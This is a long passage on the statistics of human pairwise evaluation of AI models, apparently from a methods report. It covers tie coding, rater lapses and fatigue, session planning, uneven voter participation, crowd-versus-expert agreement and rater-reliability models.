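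People produced a similar shrinkage in the dot experiment. The share of right answers was 70.3% with half-vote coding and 71.7% under forced choice. From the fitted curves, Jenadeleh and colleagues estimated that workers needed 27.1 extra dots to be right three times out of four when "not sure" was available, and 25.2 when it wasn't. Because the workers and the task were the same, a reader comparing the two thresholds might wrongly conclude that the extra button made people see less well. The team nevertheless found that the data with the button fitted the curve better and agreed better with the true numbers of dots, which is possible because a measurement can be steadier and still be biased.

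In *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) tested how many ties a ranking can tolerate when each tie counts as half a vote for each side. They compared five text generators, using an automatic measure of character overlap instead of human raters to choose the winners. They then added synthetic ties, raising the probability of a tie from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and running 1,000 trials at each step. The Bradley-Terry ranking kept a correlation of about 0.8 with the ranking by average score until half of the comparisons were ties.

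The test covers only the case where ties are equally likely for every pair. Every lead therefore shrank by the same proportion on average, and only chance could change the order. The test cannot show what happens when one model ties far more often than another, as Y does. Levtsov and Ustalov also observed that the tolerance depends on how close the models are and how many comparisons there are.

In another of their datasets, nine programs classified comments as toxic or not, and 88% of the comparisons were ties because both programs gave the same verdict. The resulting order still had a correlation of 0.93 with the order by accuracy, but the ties greatly reduced the gaps between ratings. The strongest program was right 90% of the time and the weakest 75%, yet they were only about 55 Elo points apart.

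### Do ties reduce the information in a study?

Lee drops ties and calls this a best case. In Lee's view, a formula that includes ties "can only reduce the effective information per judgment" and so cannot make a difference between models easier to detect.

As a check, Lee recalculated the preference margins of well-sampled Chatbot Arena pairs under three codings. The table shows the 10th-percentile margin, which nine in ten pairs exceed, and the number of votes Lee says are needed to detect it 90% of the time.

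| Coding of ties | 10th-percentile margin | Votes needed, as reported | Votes needed by Lee's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 0.133 | 186 | 149 |
| Half votes | 0.105 | 300 | 239 |
| All counted against the first-named model | 0.093 | 385 | 304 |

The last column uses the paper's rule, 2.63/δ². The reported numbers are in the same proportions but all about a quarter higher, and the paper does not explain why. Counting ties as half votes seems to require 60% more votes than dropping them.

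Most of that increase is an artefact, because the rule assumes that every vote is a full win or loss, and counting ties as half votes reduces the variance. A tie rate of 21% would produce the fall in the margin from 0.133 to 0.105. At that rate, the correct number of raters for half votes is 239 × 0.79, or about 188. If the analyst drops ties, the study needs 149 decisive votes, which also takes about 188 raters. The two codings also agreed in the worked example, where both gave a statistic of 1.55.

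The third coding is a stress test, not a sensible estimate. In the worked example with A named first, it would give A 36% of the votes and make B the winner.

Lee's claim is nearly true when comparing two almost equal models. A tie favors neither model, so including ties adds almost no evidence about which is better, but it does not remove any. Dropping ties raises the information per remaining vote only because fewer votes remain.

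When two models are unequal, ties can add information if the tie threshold is already known from other pairs. With the Rao-Kupper parameters from the worked example, including ties adds about 3% to the information about A's lead. For a pair that would split 90 to 10 without ties, including them nearly triples the information, because even a modest number of ties then indicates a smaller gap than you would estimate from the wins alone. So the claim does not hold for all tie models.

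The value of that extra information depends on the threshold. Ameli and colleagues' results show that a single threshold fits chatbot votes badly, and Tang and colleagues found that updating ratings after draws made their predictions slightly worse. An analyst who assumes the wrong threshold could get a more precise but less accurate estimate. Lee's practice of dropping ties is therefore easier to defend for chatbot votes than the argument for it is.

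Dropping ties does not always give the highest statistic for a given number of raters. In the worked example, dropping ties gives 1.55, whereas a forced choice gives 2.0 if the raters who would have tied lean 60 to 40. A team that plans its study from decisive votes alone may overestimate the statistic the same raters would produce in a forced choice if q is below the break-even, or underestimate it if q is above.

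## Planning sessions and detecting fatigue

Every method of counting gives a rater's fortieth vote the same weight as the first, even though the rater may be tired by then. Tired raters may click faster, keep clicking the same side, or vote without looking at the outputs. Their tie threshold may also rise, because they miss small differences when they read less closely.

The lapse rate, λ, is the share of votes that raters cast without regard to the outputs. It can rise for reasons other than fatigue, but it affects the results in the same way whatever the cause.

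### What lapses cost

Suppose model A would win a share ½ + δ of the votes if everyone paid attention, and that lapses split evenly between the two models. Then

A's observed share = (1 − λ)(½ + δ) + λ × ½ = ½ + (1 − λ)δ

so lapses multiply the preference margin by 1 − λ. This also holds if raters always click left when they lapse, provided the study randomizes the sides. The number of votes needed to detect a margin is proportional to one over its square, so lapses multiply that number by 1/(1 − λ)². The table uses Lee's rule of 2.63/δ² votes for a 90% chance of detection and a true margin of 0.10.

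| Lapse rate | Observed margin | Votes needed | A's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 263 | 70 |
| 0.05 | 0.095 | 291 | 67 |
| 0.10 | 0.090 | 325 | 63 |
| 0.20 | 0.080 | 411 | 56 |
| 0.30 | 0.070 | 537 | 49 |

Extra votes make up for the lost certainty, but they don't restore the lead. Large leads shrink the most. With a lapse rate of 0.2, a model that should win 90% of votes wins 82%, and its lead falls from 382 points to 263, a loss of almost a third. A model that should win 60% of votes loses a fifth of its lead.

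Throwing away late votes for this reason would usually be a mistake. In a simple test of which model is ahead, another vote on the same pair adds evidence as long as the chance that the voter was paying attention is more than half the average for the votes so far. If the first 30 votes had a lapse rate of 5%, later votes would help until their lapse rate passed about 52%. Discarding votes before that point would give a more accurate estimate of the lead but a weaker test.

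The calculation fails if tired raters fall back on some feature of the outputs, for example by picking the longer answer, because their votes then bias the result.

A higher tie threshold and a higher lapse rate both reduce the better output's share of votes in close pairs, but very obvious pairs can distinguish the two effects. In the threshold model, with undecided raters flipping coins, doubling the threshold from 0.5 to 1 lowers that share from 59% to 56% in the earlier example. For a very unequal pair (d = 3), the same change lowers it only from 99.7% to 98.9%, while a lapse rate of 0.2 would lower it to about 90%. Errors on obvious pairs therefore mostly measure lapses, and the lapse rate λ is roughly twice the error rate on those pairs.

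### Where a tired rater's votes go

In the earlier example, 36% of raters prefer A, 24% prefer B and 40% would press "tie". Late in the session, a fifth of their votes are lapses. If tired raters press "tie", the tie rate rises from 40% to 52%, while A keeps 60% of the decisive votes. Under forced choice, if the undecided raters lean as strongly as the others and lapses split evenly, A's share falls from 60% to 58%, which looks like ordinary disagreement.

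The rise in ties is much easier to detect than the fall in A's share. To have a 90% chance of detecting the change, a study that compares early votes with late ones needs about 360 votes in each group for ties and about 12,700 in each for A's share.

The advantage depends on tired raters choosing the tie button, which they are more likely to do if it is the quickest way to finish. McNally, Bruylants and colleagues (2017), in *JPEG XS call for proposals subjective evaluations*, showed subjects two pictures side by side, one of which flickered between an original and its compressed version, and asked which one flickered. A "no decision" button became available only after the full ten seconds of viewing, which made it the slowest way to answer.

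At one of the five laboratories, two of the 40 subjects still appeared to use "no decision" on pictures they should have been able to judge. Four others gave unusually many wrong answers, and McNally and colleagues suspected that they had either misunderstood the instructions or voted early instead of waiting for the button. The team excluded all six. A delay may therefore discourage lazy ties but lead some impatient subjects to guess. The results don't show whether tiredness caused either behavior.

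### Does a "not sure" button relieve fatigue?

Men, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons*, asked online workers which of two distorted images looked more like a reference image shown between them. They added a "not sure" button, which they said earlier work had "found useful to reduce subject stress and fatigue".

In the earlier work, the flicker test, McNally and colleagues wrote that a third option "reduces subject stress and fatigue", but this was a reason for offering it, not a finding. All subjects had the option, so the test could not show whether it helped. The standard they otherwise followed required a forced choice. They departed from it because they feared that giving each subject three sessions of about 20 minutes with few different images would cause fatigue and loss of interest.

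Men and colleagues also cited *Paired-Comparison Hearing Aid Preferences* (Punch, Rakerd and Amlani, 2001). Fifteen listeners compared nine ways of shaping the sound of speech against background noise, once with a forced choice and once with a "no preference" option. Their favorite settings were significantly more repeatable with the option. This is a good reason to consider a "no preference" button, but the finding concerns reliability, not fatigue.

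Jenadeleh and colleagues, who included two members of Men's team, later tested the claim directly in a dot-counting experiment, noting that the flicker test had produced no evidence for it. After each format, workers completed the NASA task load index, a questionnaire with six scales from 0 to 100. Median overall workload was 57.5 in both formats. Median mental demand was 77.5 with forced choice and 75.0 with the "not sure" button, a statistically significant difference. The other five scales showed no significant difference.

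The abstract's claim that the "not sure" button reduced mental load is generous. The test statistic for mental demand corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03, and a standard correction for testing six scales would raise it to about 0.17. Each format also took less than seven minutes, excluding instructions and training, so the experiment could not show how tired people become in a long task. A "not sure" button may make voting slightly easier, but it is unknown whether it keeps raters attentive for longer.

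### Session limits in the viewing standards

The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, publishes rules for tests in which people judge television pictures. Its *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023), known as BT.500, limits a session to half an hour. The first session should begin with about five dummy presentations, and later ones with about three, to let viewers' opinions settle. The analyst leaves the scores from these presentations out of the results.

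ITU also asks for a random order that balances the effects of tiredness across sessions, and suggests repeating some presentations in different sessions to check that viewers are consistent. It doesn't explain why it limits sessions to half an hour rather than 20 or 40 minutes. The limit is a sensible convention, but votes don't necessarily become unreliable after half an hour.

A second ITU recommendation is P.910, *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications*. The 2023 edition discusses fatigue together with the size of the experiment and has a separate clause on duration, sessions and breaks. ITU approved a new edition in July 2026, but the text is available only through members' accounts. Teams that must comply with P.910 should take their limits from the 2026 edition.

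Neither standard was written for essays or websites. A viewer can judge a flickering picture in ten seconds, but comparing two long answers may take several minutes, so the number of votes cast in half an hour can vary widely.

| Task | Time per pair | Pairs in half an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings, judged by experts | 21–28 seconds | 64–86 |
| Chatbot answers, read | 79 seconds | 23 |
| Chatbot answers, heard | 136 seconds | 13 |
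| Two stories of about 500 words | 108–418 seconds | 4–17 |

The times for paintings come from *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), those for chatbot answers from Broukhim and colleagues, and those for stories from *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026). The chatbot and story raters also scored the outputs, so voting alone would take less time. A 30-vote UI-Bench session would fit into half an hour if raters spent at most a minute on each pair of sites.

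### What happens as raters keep going

Broukhim and colleagues found no change in average scores over 20 trials. The estimated drift for listeners was 0.03 points on a 100-point scale for every six trials or so (95% interval −1.02 to 1.07), and readers did not differ significantly. But readers became about 16% faster with every six trials or so, and listeners about 9%. If the pace changed steadily, readers took a little over 40% less time on the last trial than on the first, and listeners about a quarter less.

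The team took this as a sign of greater efficiency rather than declining effort. That may be right, since people get quicker at an unfamiliar form with practice. But stable averages are weak evidence for it, because a rater who starts scoring at random can keep the same average. Lapses would show up as lower agreement with other raters, and the study did not report agreement by trial number. Its only attention check came at the beginning, so it could not detect later fatigue.

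*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* also used pace to test for fatigue in its study of generated stories. Annotators compared 60 pairs on six qualities, and their median times suggest that each worked between 1.8 and 7 hours. The fastest median was 108 seconds a pair, which would require reading more than 550 words a minute to finish both stories, with no time left for the ratings. The study kept one very fast annotator's data partly because that person's pace stayed steady throughout. A steady pace is evidence against increasing haste, but someone who skimmed from the first pair would also keep a steady pace.

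Fast answers are associated with poor ones in some data. In *Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer* (2026), where people judged images redrawn in the style of another image, those who failed the attention checks took a median of 4.5 seconds per question, compared with 8.6 for those who passed. Everyone had to take a break at the midpoint, so the study cannot show what effect the break had.

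The clearest sign of decline comes from a different task, sentiment labeling. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labeled texts in successive batches. Their average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the sixth and seventh, and the increase was consistent for two of the three. Runs of five or more also became more common from the fifth batch onward, when agreement between annotators fell most steeply. Tired annotators repeating labels without thinking would produce this pattern, but so would late batches in which most texts had the same sentiment.

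This check is cleaner with pairwise votes, because random placement determines how long runs of same-side votes should be. A rater who responds only to the outputs will vote for the same side as last time about half the time, so runs average two votes in a long session. If a share λ of the votes repeats the previous side regardless of the outputs, the average becomes 2/(1 − λ), or 2.5 for a lapse rate of 0.2.

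A single session is too short to show that difference reliably. Thirty attentive votes produce 15.5 runs on average, give or take 2.7, and the lapses would reduce that average to 12.6. Averaging over 50 raters would show the difference clearly. A run of five votes for the left does not necessarily mean that a rater has stopped looking, since chance alone produces nearly one run of five or more in every 30 votes.

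There is good evidence that raters speed up and some evidence that their labeling becomes more repetitive. These results don't show how quickly the lapse rate rises in pairwise votes on generated text, images, audio or code, so a team has to measure that in its own study.

### A session plan

A pilot with a dozen raters will show how long a typical vote takes. The team can then set the number of votes so that most people finish within half an hour, and schedule any second session for another day. Two or three practice pairs are probably enough, because raters do not have to learn a scale.

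Research on rest breaks suggests that a three-minute break halfway through half an hour of voting need not reduce the number of votes. *The impact of supplementary short rest breaks on task performance* (Wendsche, Lohmann-Haislah and Wegge, 2016) combined data from 705 people doing various kinds of work. Extra short breaks improved the quality of the work by 0.23 standard deviations and its quantity by 0.12, although they used up 9.3% of working time. These gains are small, and they might be different for raters.

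A minimum viewing time prevents instant clicks, but it can also make fatigue harder to detect. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* required ten seconds per pair. A tired rater can look away for ten seconds and then click, and the delay removes the fast responses that would have revealed the fatigue.

Each rater should see the pairs in a separate random order. *SIPO* (2025), a study of image generators, had groups of annotators judge 200 comparisons, with a different order for each group. If everyone in a group shared that order, they all judged the same pairs last, when they were most tired. With two sessions, half the raters should see a given pair in the first session and half in the second. A model added late in the study also needs some votes from fresh raters, or lapses in attention will shrink its leads more than those of other models.

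Adaptive pairing also complicates detecting fatigue, because ties and disagreements will increase as the scheduler finds closer pairs, even if every rater stays alert. If the team sets aside about a fifth of the votes for pairs drawn at random from a fixed list, it can compare early and late votes within that sample.

Obvious pairs are the most efficient way to track lapses. If the lapse rate rises from 0.05 to 0.2, errors on these pairs rise from 2.5% to 10%, and about 210 votes on them in each part of the session give a 90% chance of detecting the change. A hundred raters who each judge two obvious pairs near the start and two near the end would supply 200 votes per part, which is almost enough. These votes are meant to track the group, not to screen individuals. Someone with a lapse rate of 0.2 would pass about two times in three under the rule that Jenadeleh and colleagues used, which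 excluded workers with three or more wrong answers to 20 obvious questions.

Repeated pairs can also reveal a rising tie threshold, which obvious pairs mostly miss. A pair that a rater sees once early and once late gives only a blend of the two conditions. It is better to repeat pairs from the start of the first session at the start of the second, and pairs from the end of the first at the end of the second, with left and right swapped each time. If c is how often attentive raters choose the same output twice, and lapses split evenly, then

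share of repeats with the same choice = ½ + (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)(c − ½)

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the lapse rates at the two showings. With c at 80%, a rise in both from 0.05 to 0.2 lowers the share from 77% to 69%. Detecting that takes about 660 repeats of each kind, three times as many as with obvious pairs, so a small study may have to treat this result as a rough indication.

The team should then plot the following curves by vote number within the session.

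| Curve | Likely effect of fatigue | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per vote | Falls | Practice |
| Tie rate, if ties are allowed | Rises | Closer pairs |
| Share of votes for the left | Moves away from 50% | A change to the page |
| Average run on one side | Rises above its early level | Imperfect randomization |
| Errors on obvious pairs | Rise | Some pairs less obvious than intended |
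| Same choice on repeated pairs | Falls | Closer pairs |

These curves should include only raters who completed the session, or compare each rater's late votes with their early ones. Otherwise, raters who get bored and leave will be missing from the later points, and the curve may look flat or even improve because only the others remain.

If errors on obvious pairs rise while the other curves stay flat, it is reasonable to shorten sessions for the remaining raters. The team can keep the late votes already collected and publish a second ranking that leaves out the last third of each session, so readers can see whether those votes change any model's rank.

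## Volunteers, uneven participation and careless votes

A session plan depends on raters turning up, finishing and coming back another day. UI-Bench's invited professionals cast only about a third of the votes planned for them. An arena has even less control over its visitors, who choose their own prompts and leave when they lose interest.

Voluntary participation affects a ranking in four ways, and more votes help with only some of them.

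| What volunteers decide | Effect on the ranking | Do more votes help? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to come | It reflects the taste of those who do | No |
| What to ask | It reflects performance on their prompts | No |
| How many votes to cast | Intervals are too narrow, and heavy voters count for more | Only votes from new people help much |
| How much care to take | Leads shrink, or shift if voters share a shortcut | They restore certainty, not the true lead |

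### Who comes and what they ask

In 2024, LMSYS expected Chatbot Arena's users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models. Their votes may not predict what other people would prefer.

For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 paid participants through Prolific, balancing the sample by age, ethnicity and politics in the US and the UK. Each participant chatted with two anonymous models at once for at least three turns and then compared them. Across 28 models, a model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups.

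All three authors work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in showing that demographics matter. Some of the differences must also be due to chance, because many lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But chance should affect the political and ethnic groups too, so age probably matters.

If a study knows its raters' ages, it can weight their votes to match the population. Suppose 80% of voters are under 35, compared with 30% of the population, and model A wins 58% of votes from the under-35s and 44% from everyone else. A's raw share is 55%, but its weighted share is 48%, so A goes from leading to trailing. More votes from the same mix of visitors would only make the 55% more precise. Weighting reduces precision, however, because each older voter counts about nine times as much as a younger one. In this example, 1,000 weighted votes are only as precise as about 390 unweighted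 ones.

Petrova and colleagues weighted their results to census data. An anonymous arena can't do this without asking visitors about themselves. Weighting also can't correct for characteristics that nobody recorded, such as an interest in AI.

The tie option also slightly affects how much each age group influences the results. Participants aged 18 to 34 declared ties in 9.7% of comparisons, and those aged 55 and over in 12.5%. Dropping ties therefore gives the older group about 3% less influence per comparison than the younger group. A forced choice gives every comparison the same weight but may include more guesses from older participants.

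An uneven mix of prompts is easier to correct afterwards because arenas record the prompts. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 by topic. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI, and models ranked differently on different topics. A hospital or a school could reweight the topics to match its needs, as long as the topics it cares about have enough votes.

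More than 1,000 prompts in this dataset were bare greetings such as "hi there", which usually produce nearly identical answers. Voters still named a winner 79% of the time, compared with 72.5% across all prompts, although they could press "tie" or "both are bad". This resembles the taste tests in which over 70% of people preferred one of two identical samples. Jung's team took the 79% figure as a sign of arbitrary votes. Some voters may have preferred a warmer reply, and few replies to a greeting are poor enough to reject, which would help explain why the figure is above average. Either way, these votes are very weak evidence of which model is more capable.

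### What 4,000 votes are worth

Two votes by one person are usually more alike than votes by two different people. Someone who likes short answers will tend to favor a terse model whenever it appears. Let m be the number of votes per person and ρ the correlation between two votes by the same person. Each vote then adds its own variance to the total, plus ρ times that variance for each of the person's other m − 1 votes. Compared with independent votes, the variance grows by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

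design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If everyone invited to UI-Bench took part, each person cast an average of 21 votes. With a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is then 1 + 20 × 0.05 = 2, so 4,000 votes provide as much information as 2,000 votes from 2,000 different people.

Even a correlation of ρ = 0.05 means that, for two evenly matched models, the probability of choosing A varies from person to person with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. That seems plausible for matters of taste, but a team should estimate ρ from its own votes. Broukhim and colleagues report intraclass correlations of 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio, but these can't replace that estimate because they measure how much different raters agree about an answer.

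The formula counts all of a person's votes toward one comparison. In an arena with hundreds of models, most people judge any given pair at most once, so the loss for that pair is smaller. A voter's preference for short answers still affects every pair that includes a terse model. A habit of clicking the left-hand answer doesn't raise ρ if the site randomizes which model appears on the left.

Heavy voters make the loss much worse. If people cast different numbers of votes, m in the formula becomes the sum of the squared vote counts divided by the total number of votes, which gives heavy voters extra weight. The table compares two groups of 190 raters, with ρ at 0.05. In the first group, each rater cast about 21 votes. In the second, 180 raters cast 10 votes each and 10 raters cast 220 each. Both groups cast about 4,000 votes in total.

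| Votes and how the analyst treats them | Votes used | Equivalent independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| Even participation, every vote counts equally | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Uneven participation, every vote counts equally | 4,000 | 550 |
| Uneven, at most 20 votes per person | 2,000 | 1,330 |
| Uneven, same total weight for each person | 4,000 | 1,350 |
| Uneven, weight of 1/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) for each vote | 4,000 | 1,430 |

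Discarding half the votes more than doubles the information because ten people had cast 55% of them. One person's votes are never worth more than 1/ρ independent votes, or 20 in this example, however long that person stays. The last row gives the most precise weighting, but a simple cap is nearly as precise and easier to explain. The team should set the cap before it sees the results and keep each person's earliest votes, which are the least likely to be affected by fatigue.

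A cap on votes per person can also reduce bias. People who cast hundreds of votes may have different tastes from those who cast two. If so, a ranking without a cap mostly reflects what enthusiasts like.

Real arenas have such voters. One public dataset contains 33,000 Chatbot Arena votes from April to June 2023. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) found that 115 of the dataset's 13,383 users had cast at least 25 votes. These users, less than 1% of the total, averaged 59 different queries each, so they probably supplied about a fifth of the votes. Using only the average of 2.5 votes per user gives a design effect of 1.07 at a ρ of 0.05. Accounting for the heavy voters raises it to about 2.2, which makes the 33,000 votes equivalent to about 15,000 independent votes.

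*3D Arena* (Ebert, 2025) describes a site where 8,096 people had cast 123,243 votes on computer-generated 3D objects. The median was 8 votes per person and the mean was 15.2, and 3.7% of people cast more than 50. Ebert sees this as broad participation without a few dominant "super voters". But if people who cast 1 to 10 votes averaged 5, and those who cast 11 to 50 averaged 22, then the roughly 300 people who cast more than 50 accounted for about 30% of all votes.

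Outsiders can't estimate ρ or cap votes per person when a dataset lacks voter identities, as the Arena data behind *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* does. An arena could solve this by releasing a random code for each voter.

### How well crowd votes match expert votes

In its 2024 paper, LMSYS tested the quality of its crowd's votes on a random sample of 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and one of two much weaker models, Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. Berkeley graduate students, serving as experts, judged the same answers without knowing which model wrote them, and spent three to five minutes on each pair checking facts. The crowd agreed with individual experts 73 to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79 to 90% of the time. LMSYS concluded that the votes were of decent quality.

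These figures are less reassuring than they look, because everyone usually voted for GPT-4 Turbo. If two people each choose that model 85% of the time but vote independently, they will still agree on about 75% of pairs. The last column below applies this calculation to the published win rates.

| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Voters compared | Agreement | Expected from win rates alone |
|---|---|---|---|
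| Llama 2 13B | Crowd and expert 1 | 73% | 75% |
| Llama 2 13B | Crowd and expert 2 | 78% | 73% |
| Llama 2 13B | Both experts | 90% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Crowd and expert 1 | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Crowd and expert 2 | 83% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Both experts | 79% | 76% |

The expected values are rough because the paper doesn't say how it handled ties. They suggest that the crowd and the experts mostly agreed on which model was better overall, but agreed much less on which individual battles it lost.

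The win rates are more informative. The crowd gave GPT-4 Turbo 81% of the votes against Llama 2 13B, while the experts gave it 89% and 87%. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, the crowd gave it 76% and the experts gave it 83% and 89%. The crowd favored the same model as the experts in both comparisons, but by a smaller margin. According to the lapse-rate formula, random votes would reduce the margin this much if they made up 18% of the crowd's votes in the first comparison and 27% in the second.

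Carelessness doesn't explain the whole gap between crowd and experts. LMSYS attributed most of it to mistakes and to factual errors that users missed, and even careful voters will miss some errors if they don't look anything up. Unlike random votes, missed errors can change the order of two models, because they help the model whose errors sound more convincing.

*VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) made a fairer test, using votes on models that interpret images, collected from February to September 2024. It drew battles from every pair of 17 models, so no single favorite could inflate the agreement. On 100 battles labeled by three experts, the crowd and the experts agreed 72% of the time, excluding ties, and the experts agreed with one another 77% of the time. Coin flips would agree half the time, so the crowd beat chance by 22 points and the experts by 27. This made the crowd's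 votes about as informative as a mix of 81% expert votes and 19% coin flips, which is close to the lower of the two figures for LMSYS's data.

With ties included, agreement fell to 56% between crowd and experts and 59% among the experts. People who agree on which answer is better may still disagree on whether the difference is large enough to pick a winner. Chou's team also ranked the models using 516 expert labels, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.87 with the crowd's.

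Both comparisons date from 2024, when models differed more and their errors were easier to spot. Today's leading models are only a few Elo points apart, and agreement on such close pairs is probably lower.

Later studies have looked more at what sways voters. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed about 137,000 decisive votes from Compar:IA, a government-backed French arena. It found that bold text was one of the two features most consistently associated with votes, after controlling for the other features measured. On 3D Arena, one model's objects gained 78 Elo points when the site displayed them in a brighter format instead of as standard meshes. People may like the brighter format, but collecting more votes would not show whether the underlying shapes were any better.

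### What careless and hostile votes do to a ranking

*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) replaced some of 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models with random ones, recalculated the ranking, and followed three models.

| Random votes | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21st | 39th | 36th |
| 1% | 21st | 39th | 38th |
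| 5% | 20th | 41st | 38th |
| 10% | 21st | 34th | 41st |

Two of the three models moved five places when 10% of the votes were random. Random votes reduce every preference margin by the same proportion, so on average they don't change the order. One model rose and the other fell, as you would expect from chance when models have close ratings and few votes. All three together appeared in less than 10% of the battles. Zhao and colleagues report one ranking for each level of random voting, and don't show how far the models would move if the original votes were resampled. Their result therefore reflects the uncertainty of the original ranks as much as the harm that careless voters do.

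Hostile votes are more dangerous than careless ones because they all push in the same direction, so more of them would add bias instead of averaging out. Each of the three models tested rose by at least four places when 10% of the votes were deliberately cast for it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) cites several studies that found public voting sites could be manipulated with few resources.

Nobody knows how many votes on an arena are careless. Zhao and colleagues doubt that outsiders can identify individual careless votes, because careful people disagree too. In their study, four committed computer science students had unlimited time to compare answers to open-ended questions on aspects such as reasoning and writing style. Agreement was low on every aspect and worse than chance on some. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead comparing each user's overall ranking of the models with everyone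 else's, since people who disagree about single answers often agree about which models are better.

Detecting careless voters from their voting patterns requires many votes from each user. LMSYS tried a statistical test that compares a user's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs. At its stricter setting, the test caught 13 of 25 users whose inputs were obviously repetitive or meaningless, and wrongly flagged 1 of 25 normal users, all of whom had cast at least 50 votes.

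Ebert used a similar test on 3D Arena, flagging only users whose disagreement with the majority had less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of arising by luck. It flagged 31 accounts, and Ebert reports that 99.75% of users were authentic, although 31 of 8,096 leaves 99.6%. More importantly, the test can't detect most careless voters. If ordinary users side with the majority 70% of the time, someone who clicks at random would have to cast about 95 votes to have an even chance of being flagged, and the median user cast eight.

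### Estimating each rater's reliability

Instead of removing suspicious voters, an analyst can estimate how reliable each one is and reduce the influence of the rest. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, add an ability, θ, for each rater to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(rater names A) = 1 / (1 + e^−θ(ξ_A − ξ_B))

A rater with a high ability θ nearly always chooses the stronger model, one with a θ of zero chooses at random, and one with a negative θ tends to choose the weaker model. The method estimates the raters' abilities and the models' strengths together. Reversing the sign of every ability and strength would fit the votes equally well, so the method has to assume that most raters vote responsibly.

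In a simulation, Liu's team corrupted the votes of up to half the raters, for example by swapping winners and losers. The method scored at least 90% at identifying those raters, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. On real votes, the chance of ranking a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss rose only slightly, from 75.0% to 75.8%.

The method also needs far more votes per person than most volunteers cast. Liu and colleagues kept only raters with at least 50 votes, which left 42 people and 4,321 of the 33,000 votes in the 2023 dataset.

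In *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025) give each rater a probability q of judging properly and assume that the rater otherwise flips a coin. This is the lapse-rate formula with a separate λ = 1 − q for each rater. Their most useful test was a forced-choice study of 28 image-compression models in which only some raters had passed checks of their eyesight and screens. They resampled the raters 10,000 times and counted how often each method's winner matched that of an official competition.

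Among unscreened raters, ordinary Bradley-Terry found the winner 24% of the time, and the version with q found it 61% of the time. Among screened raters, both found it at least 98% of the time. Estimating reliability helped a great deal with unscreened raters, but screening helped more. Adding q barely changed the correlation between the whole ranking and the official one for unscreened raters (0.837 to 0.843), while the correlation for screened raters was about 0.92. Two of the three authors worked for Mabyduck, which sells this kind of evaluation and paid for the study.

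Both methods measure reliability by agreement with other raters. A careful 60-year-old on a site full of 25-year-olds may get a low score for having different taste, and the ranking will then reflect the majority's taste even more. Pairs with an obvious better output are a safer test of care because taste should hardly affect the answer.

### Volunteers, experts, panels and phone users

| Route | What it offers | Main weakness |
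|---|---|---|
| Open volunteers | Many people and real requests at little cost | Unknown voters, few votes each |
| Invited experts | Knowledge of the field, time to check facts | Few people with similar backgrounds |
| Paid panel | Known demographics, enforceable sessions | Some people work for the money alone |
| Short tasks in mobile apps | Very many people in many countries | Only seconds for each vote |

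Paid participants don't always pay attention. Broukhim and colleagues paid Prolific participants $12 an hour and first asked them to choose between a sensible answer and an obviously nonsensical one. Five of 53 readers and seven of 53 listeners chose the nonsensical answer. Petrova and colleagues used an AI model to detect lazy messages during each chat and removed people after three warnings. This affected less than 1.6% of participants. The check covered what people typed, not how carefully they compared the models.

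Paid participants can also let a chatbot answer for them. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 of their submissions. ChatGPT had helped with only 1.0% of the submissions, but 21 workers accounted for 64% of those cases. About half of the cases involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, so votes cast by clicking are also at risk. All 408 workers used ChatGPT at least weekly, and the study didn't cover other chatbots, so the rate for the whole platform could be higher or lower. Rankings with few raters are the most exposed, because one worker who asks a chatbot for every verdict would contribute a whole session of votes chosen by the chatbot.

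The largest forced-choice study by number of votes comes from Rapidata, a company that distributes short tasks through mobile apps. *Finding the Subjective Truth* (Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, 2024) collected more than two million votes from 144,292 people in 145 countries within a few days. Four image generators each made four images for each of 282 prompts. People chose between two images on overall preference, plausibility or fit to the prompt, and each pair received 26 votes per question.

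A session had at most three tasks. The first two questions took about 12.5 seconds, or roughly four seconds a vote. Anyone who answered too fast had to wait five seconds. Some tasks had an obvious right answer, and people who got them wrong could lose access. The paper doesn't report how many people lost access. The sample overrepresented Africa and underrepresented North America and Asia relative to the world's population, and it leaned young.

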